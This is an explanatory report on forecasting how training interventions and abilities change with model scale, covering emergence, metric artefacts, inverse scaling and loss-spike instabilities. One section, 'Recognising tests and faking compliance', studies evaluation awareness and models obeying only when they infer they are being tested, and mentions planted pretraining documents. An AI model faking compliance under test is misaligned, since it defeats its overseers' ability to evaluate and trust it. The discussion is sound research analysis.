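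Wen and colleagues found that the best alternative optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Extending that trend would suggest little or no gain in a very large model. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse late in a run as the learning rate fell, so comparing unfinished runs can make the worse optimiser look better.

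In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) think the settings explain the shrinking gain. They worked out rules for changing the learning rate and other settings as a model grows. With these rules, three of the new optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when the rules were incorrect.

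A small tuning error can have this effect because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), then

percentage change in compute ≈ percentage change in loss ÷ 0.05

so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% in compute. By the same rule, settings that raise the loss by about 1.2% are enough to make a speedup of 1.4 look like 1.1.

Poor settings may not have caused the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They tuned thoroughly up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter runs. Their figure of 1.1 also came from models trained on eight times the usual amount of data, whereas Qiu and colleagues focused on the usual amount. The gain could shrink with longer training even if the settings are right.

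The invented team could face the same ambiguity if the benefit of the comments fell from 5 points in a small proxy model to 2 in a larger one. Before concluding that the comments help large models less, the team should check whether nearby learning rates give the same result at the larger size.

### A protocol for the comments

The team could compare three shares, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, each with a matched control like the pilot's, for a total of six corpora. It would train models of 50, 150 and 450 million parameters on each corpus and reserve a larger size, 1.35 billion, for testing its forecast. Each size is three times the last, which gives a clearer trend than several similar sizes would. All the models would train on about 80 tokens per parameter, like the full model.

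| Parameters | Tokens | Comments at a 1% share | H100-hours per run | Runs | Total H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 4 billion | 80,000 | 1 | 408 | 430 |
| 150 million | 12 billion | 240,000 | 9.5 | 120 | 1,130 |
| 450 million | 36 billion | 720,000 | 85 | 36 | 3,060 |
| 1.35 billion | 108 billion | 2.2 million | 766 | 8 | 6,120 |

The small runs take about 10,700 H100-hours in total, a little over half of what one full run uses. At the smallest size, the team tries 64 combinations of settings for each corpus and repeats the best one with four more seeds. It tries 16 combinations at 150 million parameters, again with four more seeds for the best one, and 4 combinations at 450 million, with two more seeds. Trying 256 combinations at the smallest size would add about 1,200 H100-hours. That would be worthwhile if the team needed an accurate scaling law, but it mainly wants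 to measure the difference between each corpus and its control.

The team should choose the settings by their loss on ordinary held-out text. If it chose the settings that produced the most considerate answers, it would be picking the luckiest of 64 runs and would exaggerate the gain.

Holding the share constant means the number of comments grows with the model. If the effect depends on count, the small runs will understate it, so the team needs its count-by-share grid to interpret the trend. It should also use fresh comments in each run instead of repeating a small set, unless it plans to repeat them in the full run. It should test every model again after a short round of supervised fine-tuning, because the alignment pretraining experiments showed that post-training can change the ranking.

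Suppose the gains over the matched controls, in points, come out like this:

| Share of comments | 50 million | 150 million | 450 million | Forecast for 1.35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

If the team looked only at the 150-million-parameter models, it would choose the 3% share. The trends favour 1%, but each rests on three noisy points, so the team keeps both shares on its shortlist. It records its forecast, then trains the 1.35-billion-parameter models on the two shares and their controls, with two seeds each.

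If the measured gains are close to 5.0 and 3.5, the team has some reason to trust the trend for one more step. That step is large, since the full model has five times as many parameters and needs 26 times the compute. Training failures such as loss spikes may never appear in small runs, so the team has to prepare for them separately.

If the 1% share gains only 3 points, the trend has flattened, and the team should plan for about 3 points in the full model instead of extrapolating from the original trend. If the difference between the two shares' results is within seed noise, the team should choose 1%, which needs a third as many comments and leaves more room for ordinary text.

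## Abilities and faults that appear abruptly with scale

The forecast from the proxy runs assumes that the effect of the comments changes steadily as models grow. Suppose the invented team had found no gain at 50, 150 or 450 million parameters. They would then forecast no gain at any size and probably give up. But researchers have reported abilities that appear only in the larger models of a family. A fault could also appear in a large model without showing up in the small runs.

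### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that it calls emergent because only larger models have them. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. On the knowledge test MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

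A flat trend can mislead even people who train very large models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, still scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

The benefit of a training method can also appear only at scale, which matters more for the comments. In one study that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks. It helped only in models trained with about 14 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter model. A team that tried the method only on small models would have rejected it. However, the necessary scale can change. Another group soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design,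 and better training data may also lower the scale at which an ability appears.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that emergence usually comes from the scoring. They say the models improve steadily, but a strict or all-or-nothing score makes that progress look like a sudden jump.

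Suppose the loss per token of the correct answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss), which then rises smoothly. But an exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right. For a ten-token answer with independent errors,

exact match = (probability of one correct token)^10

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Exact match | Expected passes on 300 questions |
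|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 1.3% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% | 32 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% | 180 |

The probability rises by 15 points from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls just as evenly. Exact match hardly changes at first, then climbs from 11% to 60% in the last step. Early progress is even harder to see on a small test. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 75% chance of getting none of 300 questions right, in which case it would look incapable.

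Errors in real answers aren't independent, but the GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula predicts. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, the smallest models scored above chance even on exact match. Over 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option highest.

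Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for another reason. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong answer 0.03. A larger model might double the first figure to 0.04 and still fail, because the wrong answer has risen to 0.05. A forecast therefore has to cover the wrong options too, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

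The invented team could also easily produce a false jump. If its grader passes only answers that name the injured party, explain the harm and suggest a remedy, small models may score zero even as they improve at each part. Scoring the parts separately would show that progress. But sometimes the strict score is the one that matters. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

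Strict scoring can't explain every abrupt improvement. Wei and colleagues had already objected that, in multi-step problems, the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly above chance.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They pretrained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve tests. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in each language, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

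For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right answer, which has no built-in threshold. It began to rise at the same point. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, improved earlier, but that can happen when a model is still guessing and only becomes less confident in its guesses.

The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to that corpus and tokenizer. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, so a small model trained for long enough can pass a threshold that a larger, briefly trained one doesn't. But Du and colleagues' models with up to 6 billion parameters were still close to chance on the four tests after as many as 500 billion tokens. The invented team's full run would be only slightly larger than those, so it too could be near a threshold for some abilities.

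Even a jump in the probabilities can reflect a change in something quite narrow. MMLU scores tend to rise once a model has learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so part of the increase may reflect that skill rather than the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and inside single models during training.

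### Luck near the threshold

Most plots of emergence show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed. In one experiment, with 200 seeds at each size, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models succeeded and the others largely failed, with few in between.

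Doing only one run at each model size can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the share of runs that succeed rises from 5% to 30%, 70% and 95% over four model sizes, and that a successful run scores 80% and a failed one scores zero. The average score climbs steadily, from 4% to 24%, 56% and 76%, but a team with one run per size would most likely see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on language models without pretraining each one. They took a finished 500-million-parameter model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random weights, and continued training with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%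 MMLU data, all runs scored roughly 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently with 10%.

The two groups of runs remained when the researchers measured loss on the test questions instead of accuracy, so scoring by accuracy didn't create them. But the ordinary training losses formed a single smooth group, so a team that watched only the training loss couldn't tell which group its run belonged to.

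Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such abrupt changes in Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints. They used ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the models that learned the task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

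At the same moment, changes appeared in several attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each position. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model evidently already had most of what it needed apart from these attention patterns.

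Some sudden changes are more predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Their formation time varied little across three seeds and followed a formula based on batch size and context length. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an internal sign that appears before an ability does to predict when each run would acquire that ability. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign did, so a sign at step 10,000 would mean an ability at about step 11,900. The method works only for abilities with a known precursor, and nobody has identified one for noticing who gets hurt. Howe also tested it only on small models.

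The invented team planned two seeds per corpus for its 1.35-billion-parameter runs. If 30% of runs at that size acquired the behaviour, there would be a 49% chance that neither run acquired it, and even with five seeds there would be a 17% chance that none did. The team should at least look at each run separately, because an average score of 40% could mean that both runs scored about 40% or that one scored about 80% and the other near zero.

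### Few task scores follow a simple curve

A jump is only one of the ways in which a score can depart from its trend. People who forecast task scores often fit a curve such as

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved (inverse scaling), changed direction (nonmonotonic scaling), scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

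The category can depend on details that have little to do with the task. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave a nonmonotonic trend in one study and a clean one in another that used more answer options. Another test looked trendless in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. On a third test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training corpora seemed better. The 39% comes from one collection of models and tests, so a team with another set-up might find a quite different share.

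More flexible predictors do better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the records of earlier pretraining runs. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's losses on individual tokens, the network predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. An S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 points, even with the true later losses. The network picked the better of two models 76.6% of the time.

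The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another predictor, trained on past BIG-Bench results. Emergent abilities were harder for it to predict, but not impossible. Both predictors need many earlier results on the same kind of test. The invented team has no such results for its comments, and Hu and colleagues' network forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun.

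### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones, attracted attention in the early 2020s, when a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected 11 such tasks. BIG-Bench had 12 among its 204 tasks. Many of these tasks contained a trap, such as a misleading pattern that larger models had learned better than smaller ones.

Some of the declines may come from averaging across runs. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that over some ranges of model size, the average score fell as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

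Overlong answers are another possible cause. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of them, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then gave these problems to seven of the models again, with an instruction to keep answers short:

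| | Smaller models | Larger models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short answers | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

The larger models moved ahead on the mathematics and science problems. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap stayed about the same, perhaps because a model needs some room to connect the sentences.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks. Hakim chose the 115 problems because smaller models had done better on them, so some were probably on the list by chance. Almost any new prompt would change some answers and bring the gap closer to its normal value. A control with a reworded prompt and no length limit would separate this effect from the effect of brevity. Still, the smaller models lost only 3 points while the larger ones gained 26, so brevity probably accounts for part of the change.

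The comments could have the same problem, since they encourage a model to say more about every situation. If the comments' effect seems to reverse in a larger model, the team should compare the lengths of its answers before concluding that the model's judgment got worse.

### Forecasting emergence by fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning can help predict abilities that emerge with scale, although it has so far been a poor guide to other effects of scale. They gave models a task on which all but the strongest scored at chance when they had only a few examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, weaker models began to succeed. Training on more examples allowed even weaker models to beat chance.

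Snell and colleagues describe this with two formulas:

Perf = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × log(D)^a + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, which is lower for stronger models. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples. While L is above E(D), the max term is zero and the score stays at its floor, B. Once L falls below E(D), the score rises by A for each further unit of loss reduction. The constants k, a and C describe how E(D) changes with D. To forecast emergence without any fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

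Here is an invented case. A developer has checkpoints with losses from 2.60 down to 1.85. All of them guess on a four-option test when the prompt contains five examples. The developer fine-tunes each checkpoint on three amounts of data and notes where the scores leave the floor:

| Examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 3,200 | 2.35 |
| 800 | 2.15 |
| 200 | 1.98 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.73 (forecast) |

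The three measured points fit k = 0.01, a = 2 and C = 1.70, using natural logarithms. Setting D to 5 gives 0.01 × 1.61² + 1.70 = 1.73. The best checkpoint's loss is 1.85 and needs to fall by another 0.12, which takes about four times the compute if loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05). If A is 60 points and B is 25%, a later model with a loss of 1.60 should score about 33% from a prompt alone.

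If the developer had tried only 200 and 800 examples, a formula with a = 1 would have fit both points perfectly and put emergence at a loss of 1.54, which takes about 40 times the compute instead of four times. Even at 3,200 examples, the two versions of the formula differ by only 0.04, so the measurements have to be precise as well as numerous. The invented team's pilot used one model and one amount of data, so it doesn't locate an emergence point or show how that point moves.

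Snell and colleagues tested their method on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, then compared the forecasts with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests the forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, and many were much closer. But 0.1 is a larger error than it sounds, because on the invented curve it corresponds to a factor of about three in compute.

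To test how early the method can predict emergence, they left out the strongest checkpoints. The method still worked using models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The smallest fine-tuning sets, often a few hundred examples, were among the most informative because they are closest to a prompt. A set as small as the pilot's can therefore contribute to a forecast, but only when combined with results from other set sizes and checkpoints.

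Snell and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed on a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. Nobody appears to have tested the law directly on newer models. They also don't know why the law works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would eventually bring about, or it might elicit an ability that the model already has.

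The law predicts the effect of further pretraining on the same kind of text, but the invented team wants to change the text. Another of the researchers' experiments is more relevant to that. The second version of OpenLLaMA differs from the first only in its training corpus, and the researchers correctly predicted from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone that it would start to succeed on MMLU earlier. The team could similarly fine-tune checkpoints from its commented and control proxy runs on several amounts of data from the test task, and see which corpus lets the ability appear in weaker models. It would have to measure L on the same held-out text for both runs, because losses on different corpora aren't comparable.

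### Recognising tests and faking compliance

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests, so a developer would want to know at what size models gain this ability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the ability grows smoothly with model size, following a power law. The paper covered 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters and left out the Qwen family because of anomalous results.

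In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates test prompts from real-use prompts, and also asked the models which kind of prompt they had been given. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the internal measure and 50% on the direct question.

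| Model | Separation in the activations | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither family improves smoothly with size. The Gemma models get worse on both measures as they grow. Among the Qwen models, the internal measure goes up and down, and accuracy rises by about 12 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters. That rise is the closest result to an abrupt change, but it is small, and the smallest Qwen model was already slightly above chance. With 400 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the differences among the three largest Qwen models could easily come from the choice of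 questions. The Gemma decline is much too large for that explanation.

The two measures also give conflicting results. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the strongest internal separation of all, 0.873, yet it did no better than guessing when asked, and 40% of its replies were unusable. A model can contain the information without reporting it. It may not use the information either, since Manek's method finds what can be read from the activations, not what drives behaviour. These are fairly small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate from two or three sizes.

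A model fakes compliance when it obeys only because it infers that its developers are testing or training it. How this behaviour changes with scale is harder to establish, because comparable measurements over many model sizes seem to be lacking. There is some reason to expect an abrupt rise, since the model has to recognise the situation, work out what the developers want to see, and keep its story consistent. If it manages each of these half the time, independently, it manages all three 12.5% of the time, and at 90% each this rises to 73%. As with exact match, steady progress on each ability would look like a sudden change in the behaviour. Even in a model that can fake compliance, the inclination to do so may depend more on training than on size.

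At least one other unwanted behaviour seems to change more gradually. The effect of documents planted in pretraining grew with each increase in model size, although the tests covered only three sizes and could have missed a jump between them.

The invented team can watch for a fault of this kind, in which a large model is considerate only near text in the style of the comments. The team can measure the parts of this fault separately too. At each proxy size, it can check how well the activations distinguish the moral comments from the control comments, and compare the model's answers with and without text in that style in the prompt. If the activations distinguish the comments better as size increases while the answers stay the same, the fault hasn't appeared yet, but larger models are acquiring one of the abilities it requires.

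## Keeping the large run from failing

The forecasts so far hold only if the large run finishes with usable weights. The invented pilot can't show whether it will, because it took only 19 gradient steps on a model that somebody else had already trained successfully. K2-Horizon's 7B run took 1.1 million steps, and the K2 team had to rewind it 43 times. At that rate, a 19-step run has a 0.07% chance of needing a rewind.

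The invented team's full run would be shorter than K2-Horizon's. With the same batch size, the team's 550 billion tokens would take about 27,600 steps, so it might expect to rewind once. But rewinding can't fix every failure, and some failures don't show up in the loss.

### Spikes and divergence

A transient spike is a sudden rise in training loss that soon goes away. While K2-Horizon's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was training, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and then continued as before. In slow divergence, the loss climbs over many steps and doesn't come back down. Late terminal divergence wastes the most compute, because the run looks normal for most of its length and the loss starts its permanent rise only after the team has used most of its compute.

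Loss spikes became a well-known problem with PaLM, whose developers saw dozens of them. They restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, the loss did not spike, so the text alone could not have been the cause.

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, looked for the same behaviour using different hardware, code and data:

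| Parameters | Layers | Batch size | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 2,048 | No explosive divergence |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | No explosive divergence |
| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | Moderate instability |
| 546 billion | 108 | 65,536 | Prominent spikes |

The loss recovered from most of the spikes within about a dozen steps. Based on the table, instability appears to grow with scale, but it is unclear which aspect of scale is responsible, since the largest model also had the most layers and the largest batches. A high learning rate is unlikely to be the cause, because the largest model had the lowest learning rate.

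Molybog and colleagues blame Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. For each weight, Adam computes

step = η × m ÷ (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight's gradient is always +1 or −1. If the sign changes at random, m stays close to zero and, at the usual settings, a typical step is about 0.23 × η. If the sign stays the same, m and v both approach 1 and the step grows to η, more than four times as large.

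According to Molybog and colleagues, Adam works well only while successive gradients are nearly independent. When gradients become correlated across many weights, Adam can take large steps in a direction almost unrelated to the one that lowers the loss. They acknowledge that testing this properly would require similar runs with a different optimiser.

*K2-Horizon* mentions another explanation, in which v lags behind the gradients. If a weight's gradient jumps to 1 after staying near zero, the first step is 3.2 × η when v averages over about 1,000 steps, but only 0.45 × η when it averages over about 20. The K2 team and Molybog et al. both used the shorter average and still had spikes, so a simple lag can't explain all of them.

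### Growing logits

Researchers understand two slower failures better. In both, numbers inside the network grow too large.

An attention head weighs the earlier tokens by comparing a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each of them:

attention logit = (query · key) ÷ √(number of entries in each vector)

A function called softmax then turns these logits into weights that add up to 1. Logits of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%. If training makes the queries and keys each ten times longer, the logits become 200 and 100, and the first token gets practically all the weight. The head can then hardly learn to use any other token.

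This problem once disrupted the training of a 22-billion-parameter vision model. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) reproduced it in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate, testing values from 0.0003 to 0.3. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a rate that is safe for a small model can make a large one diverge. Qk-layernorm, the remedy used in the vision model, rescales the queries and keys before the network multiplies them. It also worked in the language models, allowing one with 1.2 billion parameters to train even at a rate of 0.3.

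Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a large model's divergence from the attention logits of smaller models, whose losses showed no sign of the problem. Every model whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They measured this logit at step 2,000 in models of several sizes, fitted a curve, and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that limit at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained that model without qk-layernorm, and it diverged.

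The same approach revealed a problem with ε, a small constant in the denominator of Adam's update formula that is usually set to 10^(−8). Gradients shrank as models grew, until they were about as small as ε. ε then makes up a large part of the denominator, so the steps become too small. Lowering ε to 10^(−15) improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3. A default setting that is harmless in a small model can therefore worsen a large model's loss without causing a spike.

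The other kind of growth affects the output logits, the scores that the last layer gives to every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts them to probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop all the logits from drifting together. In a 2.4-million-parameter model trained at a rate of 0.1, they became very negative and the loss diverged towards the end of the run.

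PaLM's developers had dealt with this by adding a penalty called z-loss, 0.0001 × (log Z)². The penalty is 0.01 when log Z is −10 but 100 when log Z is −1,000. Z-loss worked in the small models too. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, also prevented the problem in the larger models that Wortsman and colleagues tested.

### How rounding turns drift into error

This drift can ruin a run even though adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that the damage comes from rounding.

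The drift begins with Adam. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second one is correct. The output layer has a row of weights for each token, and the gradient on each row is proportional to the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct:

0.7, −0.8, 0.1

These numbers always add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the rows therefore cancel out and the average row stays where it is. But Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, which tends to be small for rare tokens. If √v is 0.5 for the first two tokens and 0.05 for the third, the steps (ignoring the averaging in m) are proportional to

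1.4, −1.6, 2.0

which add up to 1.8. The average row moves, and over many steps the average logit can drift a long way from zero.

This would not matter with exact arithmetic, but most large runs do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory. The gap between neighboring BF16 numbers is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, but 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits drift down by 1,025, they should become −1,025 and −1,024, which give the same probabilities. But BF16 rounds both to −1,024, so the model gives each token 50%.

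Chen and colleagues first trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 240 per parameter, at seven learning rates. The runs looked similar for most of training. Then, in several runs with high learning rates, the loss on held-out text began to rise while the output logits grew faster and faster. They call this a time-bomb spike.

To test whether rounding was responsible, they trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. The table shows how many of five seeds ended in a time-bomb spike. Blank cells are combinations with no reported result.

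| Peak learning rate | 32-bit | BF16 arithmetic, 32-bit stored weights | BF16 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | | | 0 |
| 0.003 | | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but the loss stayed stable. This is strong evidence that logit growth destabilizes the loss through rounding, at least in these small models. With the same settings, shorter runs ended before the severe growth began, so a short test would have looked safe.

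The most direct remedy is to compute the output layer in 32 bits, but this slows down one of the largest calculations in the model and doubles the memory used by the logits. Three other methods need much less extra time and memory: adding z-loss, subtracting the average row from the output layer after every step, and training that layer with a simpler optimiser that averages gradients without dividing by √v. Each kept the rounding error small and prevented the late failure in all five seeds.

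In the 404-million-parameter models, the simpler optimiser stayed stable even at the highest learning rate, where every version of AdamW failed. But it reached a noticeably higher loss than the other two methods when the output layer used BF16 throughout.

Chen and colleagues deliberately made failure likely. They left out weight decay, which would have delayed the problem, and the learning rate in the last row of the table is over 300 times the peak rate of K2-Horizon's 7B run. They acknowledge that the results may not fully carry over to larger models trained at normal learning rates. But z-loss adds so little overhead that the invented team has good reason to use it, and to log the average output logit throughout the run.

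### K2-Horizon's stability record

*K2-Horizon* provides an unusually complete record of instability in large runs. To find spikes, the K2 team compared each loss with its recent median:

z = (loss − recent median) ÷ (1.4826 × typical distance from that median)

The typical distance is also a median, so a few extreme losses hardly affect it. If the recent median is 2.40 and the typical distance is 0.01, a loss of 2.50 gives a z of 6.7. A spike starts when z rises above 5.

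When a run breaks down, the team can resume it from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back, or roll it back to an earlier one. The table's spike count excludes spikes that a rollback or restart erased from the final training history.

| Model | Spikes per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 11 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 20 | 0.1 | 453 |
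| 7B | 37 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 9 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 3 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, first phase | 40 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, second phase | 30 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The largest model was the least stable, as in the runs by Molybog and colleagues, but instability didn't rise steadily with size. The 7B model needed over three times as many rollbacks as the 32B model. Its learning rate was twice that of the 32B model, but the 3.7B model had an even higher rate and needed only one rollback. The 3.7B model had many spikes, which suggests most of them were harmless.

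The models also differed in design. The 36B and 375B models used only some of their weights for each token. The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models had a modified normalisation layer, which limits how large any single number can get. The K2 team credits this layer with improving stability, and the 375B model lacked it. But the 7B model was unstable despite having it, and the 0.9B model was stable without it. Each model also trained only once, and engineers chose some of the rollbacks, so the counts partly reflect their judgment.

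The deepest rollback in the 7B run discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens. That was only 2% of the run, but it equals 80% of the tokens the invented team plans to train on in total.

A run that starts stably can still spike late in training. In the 0.9B run, where the learning rate gradually fell, 91% of spikes began in the first 40% of training. The other runs kept their peak rate to the end, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes began that early. The K2 team suspects that the constant rate caused the later spikes. Wortsman and colleagues summarise research that fits this explanation. It describes curvature increasing until the steps overshoot, the loss jumps, and the weights land in a flatter region. A falling learning rate makes overshooting less likely.

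In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) found that loss spikes were likely when gradients suddenly grew. When they trained a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model, the loss exploded at about 13,000 steps. They could prevent spikes by starting the attention and feed-forward layers with small weights and scaling up the vectors that represent the input tokens, both of which limit how large the gradients can get.

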